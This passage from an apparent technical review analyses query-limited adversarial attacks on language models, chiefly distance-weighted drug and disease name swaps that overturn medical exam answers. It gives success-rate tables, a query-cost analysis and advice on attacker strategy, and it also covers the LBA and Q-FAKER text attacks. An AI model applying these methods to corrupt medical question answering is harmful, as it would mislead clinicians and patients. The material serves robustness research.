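Xian and colleagues tried M = 2, 5 and 10. Each update takes M + 1 queries, so a budget of eight queries allows two updates with M = 2 and one with M = 5. With M = 10, the budget runs out before the attack obtains a gradient.

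Hard labels cause a more basic problem. The estimated gradient stays at zero until a sampled name changes the answer, and by then the attack has succeeded. DiscreteZOO therefore either needs the model's scores, which PDWS does not, or amounts to testing names around the original distractor. In the second case, comparing it with PDWS mainly tests which anchor and distances work better, and provides weak evidence about the value of gradients.

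### A medical embedding and a general one

All of these methods need an embedding from outside the model under attack. The first version of the study used CODER, a BERT model that Yuan and colleagues trained further on biomedical text and published in 2022. They designed it to match different names for the same medical concept, a task called term normalization. The later version added GTE-base, a general-purpose text embedding from 2023.

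An attacker who uses one embedding for every victim model can calculate the distances once, reuse them, and choose candidates for each model by the same standard. Using one embedding also makes it easier to notice when the same name causes errors in several models. But similarity in the embedding may not match similarity in a particular victim model, so two drugs can be close in CODER even though the victim easily distinguishes them.

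The two embeddings should differ most for names whose spelling gives little clue to their meaning. CODER is trained to place "Tylenol" near "acetaminophen", while a general embedding places them according to whatever its broader training texts contained about them. In the near regime, where n is negative, better synonym recognition can undermine the test, because the attack more strongly favours any other names for the key in the list, and those would also be correct answers.

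Changing the embedding also means choosing the exponent n again. If GTE-base places most drugs at more similar distances than CODER does, the same n spreads the sampling more evenly across them. B-nearest and B-farthest sampling avoid this problem because they use only the order of the distances, although they will test different names if that order changes.

Xian and colleagues suggest two ways to improve the choice of names. An attacker could train the embedding further to find an adversarial entity in fewer queries, or measure distance between medical concepts instead of texts, which they expect to help most with general embeddings. Both would add work before the attack, and would reduce queries to the victim model only if the new distances better predict its mistakes.

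## 2024: What distance-weighted swaps did to medical question answering

Xian and colleagues tested their attack on two collections of medical exam questions. They used more than 9,300 long questions from MedQA-USMLE, which covers material for US medical students, and more than 3,800 short ones from MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical exams. They grouped the questions by whether the distractors mention a drug or a disease, and put a question in both groups if its distractors mention both.

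Each model had to answer without explaining itself and without seeing any worked examples. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer. With these simple prompts, the models scored somewhat lower than their published results. A model qualified for the tests only if it did better than random guessing, which gives 25% accuracy with four options.

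### One swap per question

In the single-query tests, the attacker had one try per question. The table shows the MedQA results for three general-purpose models from Google and two medical models. The last three columns give the ASR when the replacement name is random, close to the key (near) or distant from it (far).

| Model | Distractors mention | Accuracy before | Random | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
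| Flan-T5-xl (3B) | Drugs | 31.8% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| Flan-T5-xl (3B) | Diseases | 33.5% | 11.0% | 16.1% | 12.5% |
| Flan-T5-xxl (11B) | Drugs | 32.3% | 9.6% | 13.6% | 11.2% |
| Flan-T5-xxl (11B) | Diseases | 34.5% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | Drugs | 38.2% | 8.6% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | Diseases | 39.6% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 13.1% |
| MedAlpaca-7B | Drugs | 47.9% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
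| MedAlpaca-7B | Diseases | 49.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | Drugs | 38.2% | 12.6% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | Diseases | 44.1% | 16.9% | 21.5% | 18.7% |

Near swaps overturned a fifth of Flan-T5-xxl's correct answers on disease questions, lowering its accuracy from 34.5% to 27.6%, which is close to chance. GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested on only one of the two exams, was less vulnerable. On disease questions, random swaps overturned 8.6% of its correct answers, near swaps 11.5% and far swaps 8.8%.

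The full results cover eight models and allow 28 comparisons with random swaps. Near swaps did better than random swaps in 27 of them, by an average of 4.3 points. The gain was larger for diseases (6.0 points) than for drugs (2.7 points). Far swaps did better than random swaps in 24, but by an average of only 1.7 points.

Part of these gains comes from tuning. Xian and colleagues used the best of several values of the exponent n on each side of zero, while random sampling has no parameter to tune. If a model starts with 1,500 correct answers and the true success rate is 12%, a measured rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the best of ten independent measurements would be about 1.3 points too high on average. An error of that size could explain much of the far regime's average gain, but not the near regime's.

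On MedMCQA disease questions, far swaps raised the attack success rate from 23.8% to 31.8% against Flan-T5-xl and from 15.2% to 23.9% against Flan-T5-xxl, but did worse than random swaps against MedAlpaca and Palmyra-Med. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim model would do better to start with near names.

### Two regimes and the names that keep working

Xian and colleagues plotted the attack success rate against n and found one peak on each side of zero for almost every model, which they call the two-regime effect. In the regime near the key, the attack succeeded with many different names, while in the regime far from it, a few names accounted for a large share of the successes.

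They measured this variety with the Gini-Simpson index:

η = 1 − Σ q_j²

Here q_j is the share of successful attacks that used name j. The index is the chance that two successes, drawn at random with replacement, used different names. If 100 successes used 100 different names, the index is 0.99. If 60 of them used the same name and the other 40 used 40 different ones, it is 0.64. In the experiments, the index dropped markedly at large positive n.

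The drug names that succeeded most often included n-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar, and technetium Tc 99m exametazime, the scanning agent. The most reusable disease names included those of rare conditions and some syndromes caused by missing pieces of chromosomes. The same names dominated the far regime for every model. Xian and colleagues took this as a sign that the names are universal (they work on many questions) and transferable (they work on many models).

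The way the attack draws names could produce much of this pattern. A name far from the rest of the list is far from almost every key, so an attack with a large positive n tries it on many questions. For example, the attack might use n-acetylglucosamine on 600 of 1,000 questions and a different drug on each of the other 400. If every name succeeded 10% of the time, n-acetylglucosamine would account for 60 of the 100 successes and the index would be 0.64, although that name is no more harmful than the rest. The attack also used the same embedding for every model, so the same distant names would come up each time.

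A fairer test would divide each name's successes by the number of times the attack tried it. Far swaps did a little better than random ones on average, which suggests that most distant names are only slightly more harmful than a typical name. But a name that works on one question in ten could help an attacker, who could insert it anywhere without using an embedding or a search.

### Which option the model chooses after a swap

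Xian and colleagues propose that a near name succeeds because it is so similar to the key that the model has trouble telling the two apart. A far name, they suggest, may succeed because it is obscure in the context of the question.

*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) provides some independent evidence that models confuse entities of the same type. In its analysis of errors on questions about passages, 29.9% of the errors came from choosing the wrong entity of the right type, such as 2017 instead of 2019. Those passages contained several names or dates of the same type, and the figure does not show whether closer names caused more errors.

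If a model mistakes the new name for the right answer, it should choose the option that contains that name. It did not do so in the metoprolol example, where the options, apart from the nitroglycerin common to all four, were:

- A: amlodipine
- B: metoprolol and a statin (the key)
- C: metoprolol and ranolazine
- D: amlodipine and a statin

After n-acetylglucosamine replaced metoprolol in option C, the model changed its answer from B to D, so it cannot have mistaken the sugar for the right answer. The sugar's obscurity does not explain the change well either, since an implausible option C should make the question easier.

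The swap did change how often drugs recurred among the options. Before it, metoprolol, amlodipine and the statin each appeared twice, so B and D were equally typical of the list. Afterwards, metoprolol appeared only once, and D had the ingredients that recurred most. A student who didn't know the answer might choose D for that reason, and a model could have learned to do the same from exam questions. One example can't confirm this, but it shows how a swap can succeed even when the new name plays no part in the model's answer.

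The same thing happened with the osteomalacia question. After the attack replaced "dietary vitamin D2" with "stiripentol", the model switched its answer from the correct blood test to pre-vitamin D3, another option the attack had not changed.

A model can also choose the obscure name itself. In another question, an 18-year-old with a thickened heart muscle collapses while playing football, and the correct answer is a mutation in the myosin heavy chain. The attack replaced the wrong option "viral infection" with "Muller barth menger syndrome", and the model chose the syndrome.

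Xian and colleagues do not report how often models switched to the altered option. If changed answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third would go to the altered one. A much larger share in the near regime would suggest that models confuse similar names. Without that count, the evidence shows that near names do more harm, but not that confusion is the reason.

### Explanations that match the wrong answer

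The researchers also examined the results of a common explanation method after an attack. The method assigns each token a Shapley value, which measures how much that token contributes to the model's score for an answer. To calculate this value, the method reveals the tokens one at a time in different orders and averages the change in score when that token appears.

For example, a text with two tokens might score 0.2 when both are hidden, 0.5 with only the first visible, 0.4 with only the second visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The first token adds 0.3 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.4. The second token's value, calculated the same way, is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A long exam question has too many orders to test, so Xian and colleagues used an approximation.

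They found that the token with the largest value closely matched the model's answer before and after the swap. The values also changed a great deal, especially near the swapped name, although the patient's history, the question and the answer key stayed the same. They concluded that the attack manipulates the explanation into supporting the wrong answer as if it were correct.

"Manipulates" is a strong word for this result. Shapley values are supposed to explain the answer the model gave, so they should change when the answer does. They would be more misleading if they hid the swapped name's influence, but the largest changes were often close to that name. The narrower practical lesson is that a doctor who saw only the explanation would have no warning that the answer was wrong.

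*MedFuzz* (2024), which attacks medical exam questions by adding misleading details, examined the written reasoning of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after successful attacks. In 10–20% of cases, the reasoning mentioned none of the added details, even though they had changed the model's answer.

### The mixed effect of size

Xian and colleagues conclude that larger general-purpose models were more robust and that medical models showed the opposite trend. Their results only partly support the conclusion about general-purpose models. For random drug swaps on MedQA, the attack success rate fell from 10.4% at 3 billion parameters to 9.6% at 11 billion and 8.6% at 20 billion. But for near disease swaps, it rose from 16.1% to 20.0% before falling to 15.7%.

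The claim about medical models rests largely on a comparison between MedAlpaca-7B and Palmyra-Med-20B. The larger model was easier to fool on MedQA, where random disease swaps succeeded 16.9% of the time, compared with 8.4% for MedAlpaca. On MedMCQA the two rates were almost equal, at 15.4% and 14.8%, and random drug swaps worked less often on the larger model (10.2% versus 13.9%).

Accuracy may matter more than size in this comparison. MedAlpaca was more accurate than Palmyra-Med on MedQA but much less accurate on MedMCQA, so the advantage in robustness partly followed the advantage in accuracy. The models also differ in their training, and the researchers ran Palmyra-Med at reduced numerical precision to save time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

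Later evidence suggests that larger models are more robust, although it comes from a different kind of test. *CLINIC* (2025) made subtle changes to medical questions and measured how similar the answers of 13 models remained. The answers of small models changed the most.

### How many correct answers were lucky guesses

A model that guessed correctly has little knowledge for an attack to disrupt. To estimate how many answers were guesses, assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share K of the answers, its accuracy is

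a = K + (1 − K) ÷ 4, so K = (a − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

On MedQA drug questions, Flan-T5-xl had an accuracy of 0.318, so K is about 0.09. The model would answer 9% of the questions correctly from knowledge and another 23% by guessing, so lucky guesses would make up about 71% of its correct answers. They could account for the entire ASR of 10.4%.

More accurate models provide a check, because fewer of their correct answers should be guesses. The most accurate was JSL-MedLM3-8Bv2, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers tested on only one exam. The table compares models on drug questions. Its fourth column shows what the ASR would be if the model made a new guess on every altered question and was wrong three times in four.

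| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers due to luck | ASR if it guesses again | Observed ASR, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | 31.8% | 71% | 54% | 10.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.8% | 43% | 32% | 9.1% |
| MedAlpaca-7B | 47.9% | 36% | 27% | 7.2% |
| JSL-MedLM3-8Bv2 | 82.7% | 7% | 5% | 10.4% |

Random swaps worked equally often on the weakest and strongest models in the table, but the ASR should fall as accuracy rises if luck explained the attack's success. Near swaps also overturned 18.5% of the JSL model's correct answers on disease questions, where its estimated share of lucky answers is 10%. If that estimate is right, the attack must have overturned some correct answers that were not lucky.

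For the weaker models, the observed rates are far below those in the fourth column, so their guesses were evidently not independent random choices. A model that can't answer the question may always favour a certain letter or kind of option, and changing one distractor often leaves that bias intact.

The all-or-nothing assumption probably understates the role of luck in strong models. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing right. If the JSL model always guessed this way when it did not know the answer, about 21% of its correct answers to drug questions would be lucky, which is enough to account for the observed 10.4%. The comparison therefore rules out blind guessing as the main explanation for strong models, but not uncertainty between two plausible options.

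Random swaps control for the choice of name, but they do not show how many answers would have changed after any edit, even a harmless one. As a further control, the researchers could have reordered the options or reworded a distractor without changing its meaning, then counted how many correct answers changed. They cite earlier work showing that option order alone affects performance, so the count would not be zero.

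*MedFuzz* tested some of its individual successful attacks for statistical significance. One had a p-value below 1/30, so a result that strong would be unlikely if the added details had no real effect. Others had p-values between 0.1 and 0.63, so chance could easily explain them, even though the model's answer had changed.

### Whether the key is still the best answer

Near swaps may also introduce a second correct answer, because the names closest to the original correct answer, such as synonyms and broader terms, are the most likely to be correct too. Xian and colleagues say that their name lists contain no redundancy, but a list without repeats can still contain both a disease and one of its subtypes.

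This objection hardly affects random swaps. Even if ten names on the disease list were acceptable in place of the key, a random draw from 9,800 would hit one of them only about 0.1% of the time. The objection matters more for the near regime's advantage. For Flan-T5-xxl on MedQA disease questions, near swaps scored 20.0 points, 7.8 more than random ones. If physicians rejected 39% of the near successes as invalid, that advantage would disappear.

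The position of the peak suggests that synonyms do not explain the whole effect. Extreme negative exponents almost always choose the nearest name on the list, which is the one most likely to be a synonym. If synonyms caused the entire effect, the ASR should be highest at those exponents. Xian and colleagues instead found the highest rates at moderate exponents, mostly between −30 and −5, although random variation could also shift the position of a peak.

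They also measured how much the swaps changed the questions' meaning by comparing sentence embeddings of each successful altered prompt and its original. Average similarity was very high, especially for near swaps. But an exam question can be over a hundred words long, and changing one name barely affects the similarity of the whole text. A distractor that becomes a second correct answer would pass this test more easily than one that stays clearly wrong.

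Some of the paper's own examples are invalid. Alongside the figures on Shapley values, it shows seven questions before and after a swap, and three do not fit its definition of an adversarial distractor:

- The attack replaces zolpidem with n-acetylglucosamine in a question that asks for a sedative. Zolpidem is the key, so no correct option remains.
- A man has pinpoint pupils, slow breathing and needle marks, which call for naloxone. The model chooses phentolamine before the swap and methadone after it, so it is wrong both times.
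- A question asks which drug has special regulatory status for Dravet's syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. The answer is stiripentol, but the model first chooses tafamidis and then tocilizumab.

A fourth example is debatable because the swap may have created a second correct answer. The question is which finding would suggest a different cause for a woman's symptoms of an overactive thyroid, and the listed answer is nonpitting edema, a kind of swelling. The attack replaces the option "fine tremor" with "nonpuerperal galactorrhea", milk production unrelated to childbirth. Some pituitary tumours cause both galactorrhea and an overactive thyroid.

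These examples illustrate the explanation method and are not a random sample of the successful attacks, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are. The researchers cannot have counted every wrong final answer as a success in the reported rates, because Flan-T5-xxl got about two-thirds of the MedQA questions wrong before any attack, and its ASR would then have been far higher. The rates could still include some questions in which the attack removed the key. Others can check this because the researchers released their code and data.

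Later studies have made validity part of the test design. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) swaps drugs, diseases and other entities in descriptions of medical research, where the task is to identify the type of study. A randomized trial is still a randomized trial if it tests a different drug, so these swaps are unlikely to change the correct label. The same swap in an exam option changes the answer being offered, so matching the entity type does much less to keep the answer key correct.

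*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) first uses a language model to check whether misleading sentences can fit naturally with every wrong option in an exam question. The filter rejects uncertain cases, and the accepted questions are meant to keep their original answers. The model can also make mistakes. Physicians could check a random sample of successful swaps and estimate how many left the original answer as the single best option, as human raters have done for synonym attacks.

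### Newer models

The 2024 rates do not describe current models, and the closest later test differs too much to count as a replication. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) starts with MedQA questions that a model has answered correctly and, among other changes, expands the options to eight or nine. The new distractors closely resemble the correct answer but must not be simple broader or narrower versions of it, so "diabetes" would be excluded if the correct answer were "diabetes II". Models are also told that more than one option may be correct, and an automated agent checks that each altered question still has a consistent answer.

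Xian, Baker and colleagues have since argued for choosing robustness tests based on each medical task's priorities, in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. An exam score under entity swaps would then be one test among several, and its relevance would depend on whether the system has to choose between similar drugs or diseases in practice. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the distance-weighted attack on models from 2025 or 2026.

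## 2024-2026: How success grows with the number of queries

Most correct answers stay correct after a single name swap, but an attacker with more queries can try another name whenever one fails. The query scaling curve plots the attack success rate (ASR) against the query budget B, and its slope shows how much each additional query raises the ASR.

### Rise, bend and plateau

Suppose a share p of the names on the list would overturn the model's answer to a particular question. If the attacker draws names at random, the chance that at least one of B names works is 1 − (1 − p)^B. The expected ASR averages this chance over all the questions the model first answered correctly:

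ASR(B) = 1 − average of (1 − p)^B

The attack never draws the same name twice, but this hardly changes the result on a list of thousands.

The curve's shape depends on how much p differs between questions. For example, suppose half the names work on each question in the first third of a set, 5% work on each question in the second third, and none work on the rest. The ASR is 18% with one query, 44% with eight and 66% with a hundred. With eight queries, the attack succeeds on nearly all the questions in the first group. The next 92 queries add successes mostly in the second group. The ASR can't exceed 67%, because no name works on the remaining questions.

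Xian and colleagues measured how attack success grows with the number of queries, up to about 100, for Flan-T5-xl on MedMCQA disease questions and MedAlpaca on MedQA disease questions. In both cases, success rose quickly and then levelled off. They recommend stopping at the bend in the curve, after which further queries raise success too little to be worth making.

The remaining questions may still be vulnerable even if success plateaus at 100 queries. At the 95% confidence level used earlier for 50 failed names, a question with 100 failures could still have as many as about 290 harmful names on the disease list.

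### Results with eight queries

Xian and colleagues also compared the attacks on four models with a budget of eight queries. The table shows the ASR for random names, for PDWS in the near and far regimes, and for DiscreteZOO with the medical embedding (CODER) and the general one (GTE-base). PDWS used CODER throughout.

| Exam and model | Distractors mention | Random | Near | Far | DiscreteZOO, CODER | DiscreteZOO, GTE-base |
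|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Flan-T5-xl | Drugs | 22.0% | 29.3% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.5% |
| MedQA, Flan-T5-xl | Diseases | 27.2% | 38.8% | 24.8% | 20.9% | 23.2% |
| MedQA, Flan-UL2 | Drugs | 22.5% | 27.5% | 22.3% | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| MedQA, Flan-UL2 | Diseases | 25.8% | 34.9% | 26.8% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| MedQA, MedAlpaca | Drugs | 16.8% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| MedQA, MedAlpaca | Diseases | 21.7% | 30.3% | 24.0% | 26.5% | 25.2% |
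| MedQA, Palmyra-Med | Drugs | 30.1% | 31.4% | 31.3% | 29.1% | 29.6% |
| MedQA, Palmyra-Med | Diseases | 33.2% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 32.3% | 34.5% |
| MedMCQA, Flan-T5-xl | Drugs | 32.5% | 48.3% | 36.2% | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| MedMCQA, Flan-T5-xl | Diseases | 47.1% | 61.7% | 49.0% | 45.8% | 39.3% |
| MedMCQA, Flan-UL2 | Drugs | 26.4% | 35.6% | 22.4% | 30.7% | 26.4% |
| MedMCQA, Flan-UL2 | Diseases | 39.2% | 49.5% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 37.0% |
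| MedMCQA, MedAlpaca | Drugs | 27.9% | 37.1% | 30.1% | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| MedMCQA, MedAlpaca | Diseases | 29.8% | 43.9% | 30.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| MedMCQA, Palmyra-Med | Drugs | 28.5% | 37.3% | 31.9% | 35.4% | 35.0% |
| MedMCQA, Palmyra-Med | Diseases | 41.1% | 48.4% | 39.6% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

In these 16 cases, random swaps succeeded 13% of the time on average with one query and 29% of the time with eight, a 2.3-fold increase.

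Near swaps beat random ones in every row, and their average lead grew from 3.8 points with one query to 8.7 with eight. More queries also give the near attack more chances to hit a second correct answer, because only one of the eight names has to be an acceptable alternative. Having a physician check the successes would therefore matter even more here than in the single-query tests.

DiscreteZOO had the highest ASR in three rows: both sets of drug questions for MedAlpaca, and the MedMCQA disease questions for Palmyra-Med. Its lead was less than 2 points in two of these rows, but on the MedMCQA drug questions it beat near PDWS by 5.5 points and random sampling by almost 15.

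DiscreteZOO's results depended strongly on the kind of model. With CODER, it did no better on average than random sampling against the two general-purpose models, but about 6 points better against the two medical ones. Near PDWS beat DiscreteZOO by an average of 10.6 points on the general-purpose models and 1.1 on the medical ones.

The comparison does not show how much a gradient helps on its own, because the two attacks also measure distance from different names. To make DiscreteZOO work on a small query budget, Xian and colleagues replaced its usual ranking of positions with a random order, whereas PDWS picks the distractor name nearest the key. The two attacks may therefore replace different names in the same question. Xian and colleagues also removed DiscreteZOO's limit on how dissimilar a sampled name could be, which greatly improved its ASR.

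### When random sampling overtakes far swaps

Far swaps lost most of their advantage over random swaps as the number of queries grew. In the same 16 cases, their average lead fell from 1.4 points with one query to 0.3 with eight. On MedMCQA disease questions, for example, far swaps succeeded against Flan-UL2 17.7% of the time with one query, compared with 15.7% for random swaps. With eight queries, far swaps succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random swaps.

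The order reversed this way in four of the 16 cases and the opposite way in one. The one-query and eight-query tests used separately tuned exponents, so their results don't lie on exactly the same curve. But Xian and colleagues also found in their scaling curves that random sampling overtook far PDWS once the query budget passed the bend in the curve.

They attribute the reversal to the location of the harmful names and the bias in the sampling. A large positive exponent concentrates the draws on a small group of distant names. If those names work on a question, the attack soon succeeds. If they don't, the next few draws will likely fail too because they come from much the same region, while random draws keep reaching new parts of the list. An attacker could avoid this by starting with distant names and switching to random ones after a few failures.

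### How the embedding and the number of neighbours change the curve

The choice of embedding affected the success of PDWS mostly during the fast rise, when the order of the names matters most, and that of DiscreteZOO mostly at the plateau. Replacing CODER with GTE-base shrank PDWS's lead over DiscreteZOO for Flan-T5-xl and reversed it for MedAlpaca. Whether PDWS outperforms DiscreteZOO therefore depends on the combination of model and embedding.

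In the eight-query tests, GTE-base lowered DiscreteZOO's ASR in 12 of the 16 cases, by up to 6.5 points. Three of the four exceptions involved Palmyra-Med. A medical embedding usually helps an attack on medical questions, but it may not help against every model.

DiscreteZOO also has to split its queries between estimating a gradient and using it. Xian and colleagues tested M = 2, 5 and 10 sampled neighbours against MedAlpaca on MedMCQA, with both embeddings. ASR rose slightly faster at first with a small M, but levelled off earlier and at a lower value than with a large M. An attacker with eight queries would thus prefer a smaller M than one with 80.

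They attribute this to the quality of the gradient, because an estimate from two neighbours uses few queries but often points the wrong way. A simpler possible explanation is that, with a larger M, the attack tests more random names near the original before it chooses a direction, and any of them may succeed by itself. Testing a version that samples the same neighbours but ignores the gradient would show which explanation is right.

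### What each additional success costs

Random swaps overturned 10.4% of Flan-T5-xl's correct answers on MedQA drug questions with one query and 22.0% with eight, so the seven further queries together added only slightly more than the first. If every question had been equally vulnerable, eight queries would have overturned 1 − (1 − 0.104)^8, or 58%. Some questions must therefore be much more vulnerable than others.

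A simple model with two groups of questions fits both figures. In this model, about 22% of the questions are fragile, meaning that a swap succeeds on them 47% of the time, and swaps never succeed on the other 78%. With one query, the ASR is then about 0.22 × 0.47, or 10%. With eight, the attack succeeds on almost all of the fragile questions, so the ASR is close to 22%.

Xian and colleagues report only the two success rates. The other figures in the following table are calculated from the two-group model, using unrounded values of 22.1% and 47.0%. The calculation starts with 1,000 questions that the language model answers correctly. It assumes that the attacker stops at the first success, each try is independent, and every query costs the same.

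| Budget | ASR | Queries used | Queries per success | Queries per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 1,896 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 20.4% | 3,548 | 17 | 37 |
| 8 | 22.0% | 6,697 | 30 | 195 |

The last column compares each budget with the one above it. Raising the budget from four to eight adds 3,149 queries but only about 16 successes, or nearly 200 queries per additional success. The average is much lower, at 30 queries per success, because it includes the successes from the first few tries, which took few queries. Almost all the later queries go to questions that no name can overturn in this model.

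That last step depends heavily on the assumption that 78% of questions never change. Two measurements are not enough to determine how vulnerability varies across questions. The same two measurements also fit a smooth spread, in which most questions have a small share of harmful names and a few have a large one. If that spread follows a beta distribution, a standard choice, the ASR is about 18% at four queries, and each additional success between four and eight takes about 83 queries instead of 195.

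The two models differ much more at larger budgets. The two-group model stays at 22% no matter how many names the attacker tries, while the beta model reaches about 35% after 100 queries. The plateaus that Xian and colleagues observed suggest a large group of very resistant questions, but their curves are for disease questions. Choosing between the models would require a curve for these drug questions.

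The assumption that all queries cost the same can also fail. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that most attacks on image classifiers make this assumption, although queries flagged by a moderation system may get the attacker's account suspended.

### Queries outside the budget

The budget of eight queries includes only altered questions. The attacker must also ask the original question, because the attack applies only to questions the model answers correctly. Flan-T5-xl answered 31.8% of these drug questions correctly, so an attacker who does not know which ones must ask roughly 3,145 questions to find 1,000 that the model answers correctly.

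Including these queries changes the best budget, which becomes three in the two-group model. Each success then takes about 40 queries with a budget of one, 32 with two, 31 with three, 33 with four and 45 with eight. It makes sense to try a few names on a question after spending queries to find it, but not to keep trying for long.

Tuning PDWS's exponent also takes 11,000 queries, to test eleven values on 1,000 questions. That is more than the 8,000 queries the attack itself can use, and it excludes the further adjustment that Xian and colleagues made for the eight-query tests.

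On MedQA drug questions, near PDWS raised the attack success rate against Flan-T5-xl from 22.0% with random sampling to 29.3%. On 1,000 questions, that is 73 extra successes, with about 150 tuning queries for each. If the same exponent worked equally well on 10,000 later questions, tuning would average about 15 queries per extra success.

As in the single-query tests, choosing the best exponent biases the comparison in favour of PDWS. This could explain near PDWS's lead of 1.3 points over random sampling against Palmyra-Med on MedQA drug questions, but could hardly explain the lead of 15.8 points against Flan-T5-xl on MedMCQA. Choosing the exponent on one set of questions and measuring the ASR on another would remove the bias.

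B-nearest sampling tries the closest names in order, so it needs no search for an exponent. In the two cases where Xian and colleagues plotted scaling curves, it performed close to PDWS and was competitive with DiscreteZOO, with either embedding. An attacker with few questions and no prior knowledge of the model would probably do better with B-nearest sampling than with a tuned exponent. Its successes need to be checked for second correct answers, as do those of near PDWS.

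### Spreading the search over many questions

An attacker who finds a name that works on many questions can reuse it without searching again. The distant names that kept succeeding in the far regime are obvious candidates, but whether the search saves queries overall depends on each name's success rate per attempt, which Xian and colleagues did not report.

An attacker can easily pick the wrong name in a small search. Suppose an attacker tests 50 names on 100 questions each, using 5,000 queries, and every name has a true success rate of 10%. The highest-scoring name would appear to succeed on nearly 17% of questions by chance alone. The attacker therefore has to test the leading names again on new questions.

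If the second test takes another 5,000 queries and finds a name that truly succeeds 15% of the time, each later question needs only one query. Compared with a random name that succeeds 10% of the time, the attacker breaks even after 20,000 questions:

(10,000 + 20,000) ÷ (0.15 × 20,000) = 10 queries per success

This is the same number of queries that random names require. The 2024 tests used only about 13,100 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA combined, so a search like this would have used more queries than it saved. It would be worthwhile for a much larger number of questions, or for an attacker who can query freely now but will have only one try later.

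An attack that succeeds on one set of inputs may not succeed on another. In the grammar-correction tests by Balasubramanian and colleagues, the most harmful first names lost almost all their effect on new sentences. A distractor swap may behave differently because it changes a whole answer option, but the published results don't show whether it does.

### LBA: sampling positions and synonyms

More recent attacks with "low" budgets mostly change several words, so they can search for which words to change as well as what to replace them with. Their budgets are larger than eight queries. Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, draw 100 altered texts per round for up to 50 rounds, or up to 5,000 texts for one input. *LBA* (2026) uses between 50 and 1,000 queries, depending on the length of the text, and uses only the final label.

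The attack starts like the 2020 hard-label search, with random synonyms that change the label and a first round of restoring original words. From there, it tries to find a better altered text:

1. It picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym for it.
2. It scores the new text by how often changes at that position have already produced a wrong label, and by the text's quality. Quality combines similarity to the original, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency.
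3. It compares this score with the current text's score and accepts or rejects the proposal partly at random. A rejected proposal costs no query.
4. It queries the model with an accepted text. If the label is wrong, it updates the counts and tries to restore more of the original words.

The random element lets the search move on from a text it can no longer improve. The approach comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly.

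The table compares LBA with TextFooler, which also sees the model's probabilities, for BERT on one-sentence film reviews.

| Measure | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, ASR | 13.7% | 51.9% | 73.2% |
| LBA, ASR | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| TextFooler, words changed | 11.4% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| LBA, words changed | 14.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% |

By 50 queries, the growth in LBA's success rate had already slowed, while TextFooler's success rate was still rising quickly. TextFooler uses about 20 queries to rank the words of an average review before it changes any of them. LBA starts trying substitutions immediately, so it does better when queries are limited, even though it has access to less of the model's output.

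LBA's own sampling does not raise the ASR, however. Four rival hard-label attacks start with the same random replacements, so their ASR matches LBA's at each budget. LBA improves the quality of the adversarial texts. With 50 queries, it changed 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for the best hard-label rival.

The attack also worked on two larger models, neither of which is still current. With 50 queries, it succeeded on 89.6% of short reviews against LLaMA2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, and 71.7% against a version of GPT-4o. On longer Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, it succeeded on 63.1% against LLaMA2 and 50.7% against GPT-4o.

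Many of the successful attacks on short reviews may have changed the correct label. Ten volunteers read altered versions of 50 reviews and gave the original label only 70.4% of the time. There is no figure for their accuracy on the unaltered reviews, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave the original label to 91.5% of the unaltered reviews and only 66.2% of LBA's altered versions.

Little of this method is useful for a single entity swap. An input with one replaceable name has only one position to score, and the number of changed names cannot fall below one. As with the 2020 search, only the random first stage remains useful, because the more sophisticated search starts after the attack has already succeeded. LBA could help with inputs that have many replaceable names, such as the table columns that Koleva and colleagues attacked. An attacker could also adapt LBA's counts to record which names,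 instead of which positions, have worked on earlier questions.

### Q-FAKER: attacks without queries to the target

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) makes no queries to the target model. The attacker must know the target's task, such as detecting spam, and needs a different dataset for the same task to train a surrogate model that stands in for the target. The surrogate is GPT-2 with one added layer of about 1,000 trainable parameters.

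The attack keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. Before each new word, the surrogate's gradients shift GPT-2's internal state towards text that the surrogate would mislabel. The attack then mixes the shifted word probabilities with GPT-2's ordinary ones to keep the text fluent. It produces one altered text and does not try again if that text fails.

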